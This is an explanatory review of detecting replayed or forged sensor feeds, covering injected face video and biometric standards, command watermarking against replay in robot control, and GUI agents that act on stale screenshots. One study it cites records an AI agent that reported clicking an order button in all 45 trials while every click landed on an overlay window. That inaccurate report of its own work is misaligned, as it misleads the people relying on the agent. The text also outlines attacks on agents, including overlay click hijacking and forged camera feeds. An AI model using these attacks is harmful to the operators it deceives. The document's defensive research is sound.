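The challenge in a face check, like a code in the warehouse, can't be kept secret from the forger, who must see the screen to take part in the call. The defence therefore depends on how quickly and accurately the forger can add the new light to a false face.

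### Standards for injected face video

Companies that verify identities online distinguish two ways of deceiving a camera. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, someone replaces the data after the camera has produced it, for example with a program that pretends to be a webcam. The established ISO/IEC 30107 standards for face liveness and other biometric checks cover only presentation attacks.

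In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification on injection attacks. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* reproduces its scope and introduction. The specification distinguishes the attack method (how the false data gets in) from the attack instrument (the false data itself). A defence might block programs that imitate a camera, look for signs of forgery in the video, or both. The specification gives guidance on testing these defences, including whether they still accept genuine users. It does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic components such as secure chips.

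This is a provisional specification, not a full European standard, but other rules require protection against injection. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the European standard ETSI 119 461, which covers identity checks in person and online, makes testing and documented evidence mandatory. The US standards agency NIST revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the revision added requirements for detecting injection, and NIST lists fake video feeds, including deepfakes, among the threats to identity checks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, has added its own requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks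 and IAD assurance*.

ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European specification, is still in development. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives its planned publication year as 2027. The article also reports that iBeta, a testing laboratory, has begun testing products against the European specification.

These rules leave a gap at the camera. The experts cited by Biometric Update say a camera's firmware could technically prove its identity cryptographically, but they don't expect this to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras therefore remain easy to replace with software.

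The standards apply to biometric systems, so they don't cover a warehouse robot's view of an aisle. The robot's designer can still adapt their test plan by checking separately how false pictures could enter the feed and how convincing they would have to be, and by measuring false alarms on live pictures.

### Moving the camera on command

If a wall camera can turn, the verifier can command it to turn by a random angle and check that the picture shifts by the right amount. With the same lens as the robot's camera, a turn of 4 degrees to the left should move the centre of the picture about 39 pixels to the right. Choosing among 41 angles, from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right in half-degree steps, gives only about 5 bits per movement, but three movements give about 16 bits, or 69,000 combinations. This method has an advantage over showing a code on a screen because the whole picture has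 to change.

If a check only rotates the camera around its lens, the view from each angle is a section of one wide panorama. An attacker who has stored a panorama of the empty room can cut out the right section almost immediately.

Sliding the camera sideways is much harder to fake, because near objects shift more than distant ones. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the right, a shelf 2 metres away shifts by about 28 pixels and a wall 20 metres away by about 3. The forger therefore has to know how far away everything is and fill in areas the shelf previously hid. A moving robot produces this effect all the time, and the next section describes how small random changes to its commands can serve as the challenge.

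### Radar and other sensors that send a signal

Radar, sonar and laser scanners send out a pulse and measure what comes back. These active sensors can issue a challenge without extra equipment by withholding a pulse at a random moment. If the sensor still receives a strong signal, something else must be sending it. PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication) uses this idea.

The robot's distance sensor loses a measurement each time it withholds a pulse. If it measures 20 times a second and withholds one pulse in ten, it goes 100 milliseconds without a reading about twice a second, and the robot travels 15 centimetres during each gap.

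*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to evade PyCRA. A digital sensor measures the incoming signal only at certain moments, so an attacker who notices that the pulse has stopped and switches off the false signal before the next measurement leaves no evidence. For example, if the sensor measures 10 microseconds after withholding its pulse, an attacker whose equipment reacts in 2 microseconds can switch off the signal in time.

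The researchers demonstrated this on a medical drop counter, which monitors how fast fluid flows into a patient. They needed only a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical components. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing active sensors existed at the time. Measuring more often would make the attack harder, but an attacker can compensate by buying faster parts.

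A sensor can also vary its pulses, for example by giving each one a random pattern and accepting only echoes that match it. An attacker then has to receive a pulse before copying it, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker's own equipment. Since radar waves travel at the speed of light, each microsecond of delay makes the object appear 150 metres farther away. Varying the pulses rules out some false obstacles, although an attacker might still drown out the echo of a real one.

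### How much time a live forger has

Valente and Cárdenas suggested that their system might resist pasted codes because a forger would have little time. In 2015, programs that hide traces of forgery needed a lot of computing, and it was unclear whether they could finish before the verifier checked the picture. The system waited one second after sending a challenge. The researchers noted that a shorter wait would make forgery harder, but they did not measure how long a forger would need.

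One second was always enough for the simplest version of the attack, which is to copy the QR code into old footage. This means moving some tens of thousands of pixels, which a computer can do in far less than the 33 milliseconds between frames. The time limit could matter only for matching the light, noise and compression, which is harder. A forger can do much of that work beforehand by preparing the old footage, leaving only the effect of the challenge to add.

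The time left for this work is

*forger's time = verifier's deadline − normal delay*

If a security camera's pictures normally take 150 to 250 milliseconds to arrive, a one-second deadline gives a forger at least 750 milliseconds to produce a fake. A deadline of 250 milliseconds, the shortest that doesn't reject live pictures, leaves at most 100. The verifier can remove most of that remaining time only by making the normal delay more regular. Even then, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second leave an uncertainty of up to about 50 milliseconds.

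Advances in video generation since 2025 have made it much less safe to assume that a forger is slow. Several companies have demonstrated models that generate video in real time and respond to a user's controls. These demonstrations don't show whether a forger could answer a challenge in time, because a model can produce 30 frames a second and still take half a second to react to something new. The forged video of an aisle would also have to match the real aisle closely enough to fool the agent and pass any forensic test.

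The NIST and European rules show that the identity industry already treats live forgery as a practical threat to single-camera video. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than four billion injection attacks by 2028, but this figure is less informative because it comes from a market report that Biometric Update co-published and includes simple replays as well as live forgeries.

A designer should therefore assume that a forger can fake the camera's view of an on-screen code within a second, and should not rely on a shorter deadline without testing it against current forgery tools. A response that involves the whole scene, such as shadows from a moving lamp or the shift between near and distant shelves as the camera moves, is still much harder to forge. It is uncertain how long this will remain true, because generated video is increasingly able to relight a scene and change the viewpoint.

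If the sensor signs each whole frame, nobody without the key can paste a code onto an old frame, however fast they work. A visual challenge catches an old recording played on a screen in front of the lens, which a signature can't detect. To defeat both without stealing the key, the attacker has to film the current challenge with another camera, add it to the false scene and display the result to the robot's camera. With ordinary equipment, the extra camera and screen can add up to 50 milliseconds of delay, not counting the time needed to alter the picture.

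## Testing the feed with small random changes to the agent's commands

A moving agent can test its camera without an installed screen or lamp, because every command it sends to its motors changes what the camera sees next. If the agent adds a small, secret random amount to each command, a live feed must show the effects of those amounts, while an earlier recording won't match them. Engineers call this addition a watermark, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of an illegally copied film.

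### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known case of replayed sensor readings is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code and what was known of the plant. One version infected the controllers for the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges. It recorded the incoming sensor values for 21 seconds, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The plant's own control program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The control-room screens and any software alarms also received the recording.

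A later version of Stuxnet sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet had replayed the pressure feed, but in this attack it suspended the control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Since the rotors normally spin at a constant speed, a frozen value looked right. Many accounts describe this attack as a replay, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

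Comparing the feed with stored readings might have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop, but not a longer recording. In 2009, a year before security researchers discovered Stuxnet, Mo and Sinopoli proposed watermarking to detect this kind of replay.

### A random wobble in the steering

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight down an aisle. For each frame, its program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, stores the number and adds it to the steering command. One unit of steering shifts the picture by one pixel, which is a turn of about a tenth of a degree with the camera described earlier. These random numbers are the watermark. They have a standard deviation of *s* pixels, so their variance is *s²*. The error in measuring the shift has a variance of 1.

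The residual is the measured shift minus the shift that the whole command, watermark included, should have caused. On a live feed, only the measurement error is left, so the residual has a variance of 1. A recording shows the effect of the random number drawn when the robot made the recording:

*residual = old watermark − current watermark + measurement error*

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up to *1 + 2s²*. Here are five frames with *s* = 1:

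| Current watermark | Shift in live picture | Residual if live | Shift in recording | Residual if replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| −0.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| −1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The average squared residual is 0.9 for the live feed and 3.0 for the recording, close to the expected 1 and 3.

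A test that measures only the size of the residuals can miss a frozen picture. A frozen picture never shifts, so the residual is the current watermark with its sign reversed. With *s* = 1, its variance is 1, the same as on a live feed. The receiver should therefore also check whether the residuals are correlated with the watermark. They are perfectly negatively correlated with it on a frozen feed and uncorrelated on a live one.

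The receiver can also use the stored random numbers to measure how late a feed is, by correlating them with the measured shifts at different delays, as it did with the gyroscope's readings. With *s* = 0.5 and 200 frames, the correlation is about 0.45 at the correct delay and typically within 0.07 of zero at any other. Unlike the gyroscope comparison, this works when the agent moves in a straight line.

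### Why an ordinary residual test misses a replay

The robot's rotation in one frame doesn't depend on its rotation in the frame before, which kept the example simple. Most quantities carry over. If the robot is 10 centimetres left of the aisle's centre, it will still be about there in the next frame. Mo and Sinopoli's analysis covers such machines. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, restate its theorems for a linear system:

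*x_(k+1) = A x_k + B u_k + w_k*

*y_k = C x_k + v_k*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| *x_k* | True state at step *k* | Distance from the centre line, in centimetres |
| *u_k* | Command | Sideways correction, in centimetres |
| *y_k* | Sensor reading | Distance measured from the picture |
| *A* | How the state carries over to the next step | 1 |
| *B* | Effect of the command on the state | 1 |
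| *C* | How the state appears in the reading | 1 |
| *w_k* | Random disturbance, such as an uneven floor | Variance 1 |
| *v_k* | Sensor noise | Variance 1 |

For a machine with several states or sensors, *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices (grids of numbers), but the equations look the same.

The controller can't see *x_k* directly. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings. At each step the filter predicts the state, compares the prediction with the new reading and corrects its estimate:

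*p_k = A e_(k−1) + B u_(k−1)*

*r_k = y_k − C p_k*

*e_k = p_k + K r_k*

*u_k = L e_k*

Here *p_k* is the prediction, *r_k* the residual and *e_k* the corrected estimate. *K* sets how much a new reading changes the estimate, and *L* turns the estimate into a command. If the designer of the aisle controller weights centring the robot and keeping corrections small equally, the best values are *K* = 0.62 and *L* = −0.62.

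#### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals from the last *T* steps, after dividing each by its normal variance:

*g_k = sum over the last T steps of r² / (normal variance of r)*

With several sensors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the residuals' covariance matrix, which also accounts for correlations between the residuals. On a live feed, *g_k* has an average of *m × T*, where *m* is the number of readings per step, and follows a chi-squared distribution, which the designer can use to set the alarm threshold. With one reading per step and a window of 10 steps, a threshold of 23.2 gives a false alarm in 1 percent of windows.

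An ordinary test of this kind has trouble with replays because the controller responds to the recording as it responded to the original readings. Combining the filter's equations gives

*p_(k+1) = M p_k + (A + BL) K y_k, where M = (A + BL)(I − KC)*

and *I* is the identity matrix, or just 1 in the aisle. This equation held when the attacker made the recording, and it holds again during the replay with the same readings *y_k*. If *d_k* is the difference between the prediction now and the prediction then, the readings cancel:

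*d_(k+1) = M d_k*

In the aisle, *M* is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.15. If the predictions differ by 10 centimetres when the replay begins, the difference shrinks to 1.5 centimetres after one frame, 0.2 after two and 0.03 after three. From then on, the residuals are nearly the same as those from the day of the recording, which were normal. The calculation no longer uses the robot's true position, so the robot can drift into the shelves without affecting the test.

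If *M* is stable, meaning that repeatedly multiplying by it shrinks every difference to zero, the detection rate during a replay falls to the false-alarm rate. If *M* is unstable, the difference grows and the detection rate approaches 100 percent. *M* is always stable in a system with only one state and the best *K* and *L*, so the detector can't reliably distinguish a replay from normal operation. In larger systems, *M* can be stable or unstable.

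#### What the watermark changes, and what it costs

With a watermark *φ_k* added to each command, the difference no longer dies out:

*d_(k+1) = M d_k + B (φ_k − φ'_k)*

where *φ'_k* is the watermark from the time of the recording. Every step adds a new mismatch, even after the starting difference has gone. According to the theorem that Liu and colleagues restate, the average contribution of each step to the chi-squared sum rises from *m* to

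*m + 2 tr(Cᵀ R⁻¹ C U)*

Here *R* is the normal covariance of the residuals, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and *tr* is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. *U* is the part of the mismatch's covariance that one watermark sequence causes. It satisfies *U = M U Mᵀ + B Q Bᵀ*, where *Q* is the covariance of the watermark. The factor of 2 is there because the old and current watermarks both contribute. In the aisle, the average rises from 1 to about 1 + 0.78*s²*, with *s* now in centimetres.

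The price is worse control. Mo and Sinopoli measure it with a cost *J*, the long-run average of the squared state and the squared command, weighted by matrices *W* and *V*. The watermark increases this cost by

*tr[(V + Bᵀ S B) Q]*

where *S* measures how much future cost a deviation now will cause. In the aisle both weights are 1, *S* is 1.62 and the cost without a watermark is 2.24. A watermark with a standard deviation of half a centimetre adds 29 percent to that, and one of a full centimetre more than doubles it. Whether this matters depends on the task. A pallet robot in a wide aisle can afford to wander by a centimetre, but a robot that inserts pins into circuit boards can't.

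### Detection time against watermark strength

In the steering example, the residual's variance is 1 if the feed is live and *1 + 2s²* if it is a replay. Each new residual shifts the odds between these two explanations. During a replay, it multiplies the odds in favour of "replay" by a factor whose logarithm averages

*D = ½ (2s² − ln(1 + 2s²))*

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two explanations. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about *ln(1,000) / D* frames on average. With *s* = 0.5, *D* is 0.047, so this takes 146 frames, or 4.9 seconds at 30 frames a second. With *s* = 1, it takes 15 frames, or half a second.

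The receiver can do better, because it knows the watermark it sent. During a replay, a large positive watermark makes a large negative residual likely, and a test on size alone ignores this. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, test the residual and the watermark together with a cumulative sum. In the steering example, the divergence becomes

*D = ½ (2s² − ln(1 + s²))*

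| *s*, in pixels | Added variance | Time using only the residuals' size | Time using the watermark too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 39 minutes | 46 seconds |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 64 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The joint test's use of the watermark matters most when the watermark is weak. Halving *s* from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the size-only test 13 times slower but the joint test only about 4 times slower. With either test, the loss in control performance falls to a quarter of what it was.

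The robot repeats the test 30 times a second, so a threshold of 1,000 to 1 odds could allow a false alarm as often as every 33 seconds. Naha and colleagues set the threshold at the logarithm of the chosen average number of samples between false alarms. Raising that number from 1,000 to 2.6 million, or one day of samples, only about doubles the detection delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm. For the joint test at *s* = 1, the delay rises from 0.35 to 0.75 seconds. These figures are estimates, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

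Real motors also respond with a delay. If the wheels take two frames to react, the newest residual doesn't yet reflect the newest watermark, so pairing the two doesn't improve detection. Naha and colleagues therefore pair each residual with the watermark from the right number of steps earlier. A designer has to measure the motors' delay before relying on the joint test.

### Moving the test to camera pictures

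These calculations need a formula that connects commands to readings. It is easy to calculate how far a picture shifts when a robot turns, but nobody has a simple equation for how every pixel changes when an arm moves. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, by Parameshwaran and colleagues, replaces the formula with a neural network that learns to predict pictures in a compressed form.

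A neural network encoder reduces each colour-and-depth picture to 64 numbers. The predictor uses those numbers and the watermarked command to estimate the 64 numbers for the next frame. It repeats this for four frames, feeding each estimate into the next step. The program then encodes the four pictures that arrived and subtracts the predictions, which gives a residual of 256 numbers. It adjusts the residual using the average and covariance measured on clean runs, then updates its estimated probability that a replay is under way.

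A third network sets the strength of the watermark from the encoded picture, the command, the previous strength and the current belief. Training penalised it for large watermarks, for disturbing the motion and for letting the robot get too close to a person, and rewarded it for a belief far from 50 percent. It can therefore strengthen the watermark when the evidence is unclear and weaken it when the evidence is clear.

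The random watermark added to the robot's commands can be fairly large. Its standard deviation can reach 0.3, and the commands range from −1 to 1 in each of three directions.

#### Results in simulation

Parameshwaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm, that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Each replay came from a second run that had started in the same state, so the switch to the recording was hard to see. In 29 of 30 replays, the belief crossed its threshold only after the attack began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other, it crossed both before and after. It also crossed in 6 of 30 runs without a replay, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent.

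Without a watermark, the program detected none of the 30 replays. The program's models of live and replayed input differ only in the extra spread that the watermark should cause. With no watermark, the two models are identical, so by the paper's formulas the program's estimated probability of a replay stays at its starting value of 1 percent whatever the pictures show. The comparison therefore confirms only that this detector needs a watermark, and another test might have caught some of the replays without one.

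A separate set of replays tested how much detection helped. When the belief stayed above 90 percent for long enough, a supervisor program took over and slowed the arm to a stop using only the arm's joint sensors.

| 30 replays with a watermark | No stopping rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm | 20 | 0 |
| Reported minimum distance | 2.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
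| Final average speed | 14 cm/s | 0.3 cm/s |

The stopping rule clearly helped in this task, though zero in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack. Each replay began two seconds into the run, so those two false stops happened in only about a minute of normal operation across all the runs. A warehouse robot that stopped falsely twice a minute would be useless. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are consistent with the six false alarms on clean runs.

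Parameshwaran and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can interrupt the task and that neither the training penalty nor the stopping rule formally guarantees safety. They have yet to test the method on a physical robot with delays in its sensors and motors, or in scenes where the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped. Their stopping rule also assumes that nobody has tampered with the joint readings, which Shen and colleagues forged in the attack described earlier.

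### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to limit the loss of control performance is to put the watermark where it is easiest to detect. Both this loss and the rise in the chi-squared average are proportional to the watermark's covariance. Liu and colleagues explain that, for a given loss, one optimal choice is therefore to put the whole watermark into a single direction, meaning one fixed combination of commands. For the warehouse robot, this would probably be steering, because a turn of a tenth of a degree moves the whole picture by a pixel, while a small change of speed hardly moves distant shelves.

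The random numbers don't have to be independent from one frame to the next. A slowly varying watermark can disturb some machines less, because the designer can choose frequencies that affect the readings strongly but have little effect on the machine's performance. But if each number depends on earlier ones, an attacker may be able to work out part of the next value from the last few, and that part is then no longer evidence that the feed is current.

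The robot can also use the watermark intermittently, for example at *s* = 1 for one second in every five. The average performance loss is the same as with a constant watermark of *s* = 0.45. With the size-only test, the average detection delay falls from 7.2 to about 2.5 seconds, because that test works better with strong bursts. With the joint test, both schemes take a little over two seconds. With either test, a replay that starts just after a burst goes unnoticed for at least four seconds, or six metres of travel.

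Some designs watermark the sensor readings instead of the commands. The sensor passes its output through a secret filter, and the receiver reverses the filter before using the data, so the watermark doesn't affect control. Naha and colleagues note that this may fail if the attacker can reach the signal before the sensor adds the watermark. Signatures have the same limit. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) presents a method that analyses the frequencies in the signals instead of adding noise. It is designed for systems whose commands and readings travel over a noisy channel.

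The formulas also assume that the designer knows *A*, *B* and *C*, which can be expensive to measure and may change as a machine ages. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues estimate the system while the watermark is running. The watermark that degrades control least disturbs the system in one direction, but learning the system requires disturbing it in all of them. Their algorithm therefore narrows the watermark gradually, and they prove that the estimates still converge to the true values for systems that are linear and already stable.

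### Leaked watermarks and attackers who know the machine

A watermark protects the feed only while it stays secret. An attacker who can read the commands on the robot's network can add the watermark's expected effect to old readings. Stuxnet, for example, ran on the controllers, so it could have read any watermark they generated. The program that draws the random numbers and checks the feed should therefore run on separate hardware, and the commands need encryption on their way to the motors.

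A partial leak slows detection but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each of the robot's two wheels gets its own random change to its command, and each change contributes half of the steering watermark's variance. An attacker who can read and reproduce only the left wheel's part leaves a residual variance of *1 + s²*. At *s* = 1, the size-only test needs 45 frames instead of 15. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a watermark designed to withstand this kind of attacker, who knows the system and can read some of its commands and sensors.

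An attacker may not need to read the commands. Suppose someone pushes the robot three centimetres off course, reads its true position and subtracts the three centimetres before passing the reading on. The altered reading still contains the effect of the current watermark, so the residual looks normal. This live forgery requires knowing how the robot responds to a push. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* likewise concludes that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches attackers who only eavesdrop on the data, but fails against those who also infer the system's model.

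One response is to make that model harder to learn. Liu and colleagues describe a later scheme that uses several watermarks. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a "moving target" approach, in which the defender changes the system's dynamics so that an attacker's model goes out of date. This works as long as the changes come faster than the attacker can learn them.

Cameras have a further weakness, because the live pictures show the watermark's effect. If the watermark changes only the robot's steering, a forger can measure how far each live picture shifts and move the recorded picture by the same amount. The altered recording then passes the test because its motion is current, even though it still shows yesterday's shelves and leaves out the forklift.

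Small changes in speed are harder to copy than changes in steering, because near and distant objects shift by different amounts. If the robot drives 10 percent faster for one frame, a shelf edge two metres ahead and one metre to the side moves by an extra 0.7 pixels, while one ten metres ahead moves by only an extra 0.03. These small shifts give the receiver a much weaker signal to measure. Speed changes are therefore better suited to catching a forger than a plain recording, and a designer who expects both should probably watermark steering and speed together.

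### Agents that are not moving

A fixed wall camera has no motors to command, and a robot waiting in an aisle has switched its motors off. The watermark then leaves no trace in the picture, so the test has nothing to measure, like the gyroscope comparison in an idle scene. A parked robot could turn from side to side by a fraction of a degree, which uses some energy and causes some wear. The movement may be unacceptable next to a person or while the robot is holding a load.

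In the design by Parameshwaran and colleagues, the supervisor drops the watermark as soon as it begins to stop the arm after an alarm. Once the arm is still, the watermark test therefore cannot confirm whether the camera feed has returned to normal. To test the feed, the robot would have to move again or use a check that works at rest, such as a random code on a screen in view.

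## Software agents that act on old screenshots

A software agent that operates a computer has no motors to carry a watermark and usually no second sensor. Its frames are screenshots, which come much less often than the warehouse robot's camera frames. A typical agent takes one screenshot per step and sees nothing until the next.

At each step, the agent sends a screenshot to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model takes several seconds to return an action, such as a click 640 pixels across and 378 down. The agent's program passes the click to the operating system, and it lands on whatever is at that position by then. The program then pauses and takes the next screenshot.

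Suppose an agent handles the warehouse's orders. A customer wants to cancel order 1041, which is in the third row of a list with the newest orders first, so the agent decides to click the Cancel button in that row. While it is reasoning, a new order arrives at the top and every row moves down by one, so the click cancels order 1042 instead.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call such an action stale. They write *v(action, screen)* for a value that is 1 if an action is valid on a screen and 0 if it isn't. An action is stale when

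*v(action, screen observed) = 1 and v(action, screen at the click) = 0*

The definition excludes ordinary mistakes. If the model misreads the list and picks the wrong row, its action was already invalid on the screenshot. An old screenshot also isn't enough to meet the definition, because a click on a Help button that hasn't moved is still valid after ten seconds.

### The chance of a change before the click

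The time between the screenshot and the click averages 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a widely used set of test tasks in real desktop software. Suppose that changes relevant to the agent's next action happen at random, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one during the gap is

*1 − e^(−6.51 / 60) ≈ 0.10*

Over 20 steps, the gaps add up to 130 seconds, and the chance rises to

*1 − e^(−130 / 60) ≈ 0.89*

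An agent that faces a 10 percent risk at each step is therefore very likely to encounter at least one such change in a task of ordinary length.

The 6.51-second average comes from Xu (2026), *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. Xu ran ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 on a virtual Ubuntu computer and timed the gap between capturing each screenshot and sending the resulting action. The gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks, the true average for this set-up could plausibly be from about 4 to 9 seconds. In a later test on a simple checkout page, the same model averaged 4.06 seconds. Xu also cites gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones, from *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit the delay.

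Other models can be much slower. Su and colleagues' main agent spends about 16 seconds reasoning per step, based on the timings they report.

The assumed rate of one relevant change a minute matters just as much, and the actual rate varies widely between screens. When Su and colleagues ran an ordinary agent on OSWorld, the area around the target changed before the agent acted in only 1.2 percent of the actions aimed at a particular point. On web pages built to keep changing, with the check for this problem switched off, the figure was 15.9 percent. The 10 percent in the example is therefore too high for a quiet desktop and somewhat low for a live dashboard.

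### Waiting a fixed time

Most agents pause for a set time after each action to let the page load. In OSWorld's official agent scripts, the pause ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. Su and colleagues measured how long the screen took to settle and found a median of 1.22 seconds and an average of 2.14 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent of cases took more than 15.8 seconds. A pause long enough for 99 percent of steps would waste an average of almost 14 seconds per step, or more than four minutes over 20 steps. With a two-second pause, the agent wastes far less time but sometimes captures a half-loaded page.

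A pause before the screenshot, however long, would not have saved order 1042, because the list moved after the screenshot was taken, while the model was reasoning.

### Checking just before the click

An agent can take a second screenshot immediately before it clicks and compare it with the first. Xu built a check of this kind, called Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), which runs three tests:

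1. It cuts out a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position from both screenshots and computes their structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. It cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
2. It counts the pixels outside the square that have changed by more than 20 of 256 grey levels, and cancels the click if they exceed 0.2 percent. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, that is about as many pixels as a 64-by-64 icon contains.
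3. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Xu tested the check against a program that altered the screen one second after the agent's screenshot. In one test without the check, a window appeared over an order button, and all 45 clicks by Claude Opus 4.6 landed on the window. Each time, the agent reported that it had clicked the button. When turned on, the check cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which a window or notification appeared. In the closest case, the similarity score was 0.89, just below the threshold for letting the click through.

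The check failed when the change was invisible. Xu placed a transparent layer over a web page, so the page looked the same but the click went somewhere else. The check cancelled only 1 of 45 clicks, and that was because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. Detecting such a layer requires reading the page's structure as well as its pixels.

There were no false alarms in 30 normal trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be nearly one in ten. The trials also ran on a quiet desktop, where less than 0.05 percent of pixels changed each second. A live dashboard can change far more than that with every refresh, and a pixel test can't distinguish a harmless refresh from one that moves the button.

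Some designs therefore compare meanings. *UIAnchor* (2026), a system for phone agents, measures how well the model's description of its target matches the text of the elements now on the screen. It acts on a strong match, and on a middling one it acts but logs the action for later checking. *Tactile* (2026), a system that connects models to desktop software, can reject a chosen target as stale, and where possible it activates a named element instead of clicking a position. Either approach could help with the order list, but only if the description includes the order number, because every row has a "Cancel" button.

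The screen can still change in the short gap between a check and the click. Xu measured the whole check at less than 0.1 seconds. If one relevant change happens per minute, the chance of a change in that time is below 0.2 percent per step and about 3 percent over 20 steps.

### Watching the screen continuously

A check before the click also comes late, because the model may have spent ten seconds reasoning about a screen that changed after one second. NightWatch, which Su and colleagues built, monitors the screen continuously with a second, much smaller model called the watcher. It does not change the agent's own model or instructions. The watcher has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs on a single graphics card.

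NightWatch captures ten frames a second and first applies a frame-difference test like those for frozen pictures. If enough of the screen has changed, it sends the watcher the agent's last screenshot, the current screen and close-ups of the relevant areas. The watcher answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared or the target is still in the same place. It outputs a probability for each answer, without any written reasoning. Ordinary code compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds and can intervene in three ways.

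| Intervention | When | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the model reasons | A new dialog, error or page is at least 50% likely | Cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen |
| Void | Just before the action | A missing, covered or changed target, or a new dialog, is at least 80% likely | Discards the action and starts again |
| Wake | After the action | The screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, is at least 99% likely to be settled and less than 50% likely to be loading | Takes the next screenshot at once |

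In one test, the agent had to click a cyan square in a game. The squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce the click, so it would have landed on an orange one. The watcher estimated a 97 percent probability that the target was gone, so NightWatch discarded the click. The agent's next click was correct.

NightWatch allows at most two interrupts and two voids per step and waits at most ten seconds after an action, so that a page that keeps changing can't block the agent forever.

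#### Results on desktop and web tasks

Su and colleagues compared the three remedies on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages change while the agent works. They ran every task three times. These are the results with the larger of their two agents, MiMo-V2.6-Flash:

| | Fixed wait | Check before the click (PUSV) | NightWatch |
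|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks: success | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Desktop tasks: total time per task | 666 s | 701 s | 615 s |
| Desktop tasks: share of time wasted | 16.3% | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| Desktop tasks: steps with any significant screen change before the action | 17.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Dynamic web tasks: success | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |

On the desktop, NightWatch saved time without measurably changing the success rate. The share of time wasted on idle waiting and on steps lost to old or half-loaded screenshots fell from 16.3 to 7.7 percent. The whole task became only 8 percent faster, because the model's reasoning takes most of the time. The success rates, 68.0 and 66.3 percent, differ by less than the variation of about 4 points between repeated runs of the same method.

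These desktop results provide little evidence about stale actions. NightWatch voided an action only about once in 33 tasks, and the share of targets that changed before the agent acted fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 percent. Most of the gain came from waking the agent earlier.

The dynamic web tasks are a better test of the other two interventions. Success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, but those seven extra successes in 147 runs could be chance. With the smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, success stayed at 34.7 percent. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed wait inside their own controller, success was 33.3 percent instead of 39.5, so a difference of several points can arise without any watcher. The direct measurement is more convincing, as 15.9 percent of targets had changed before the action with voiding switched off, compared with 3.6 percent with it on.

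The pre-click check did worst on these pages, mostly on live dashboards and short-lived notifications. It also took 1.4 seconds per checked click on the desktop, longer than Xu had found, and each time a click was cancelled, the agent had to discard reasoning it had already finished.

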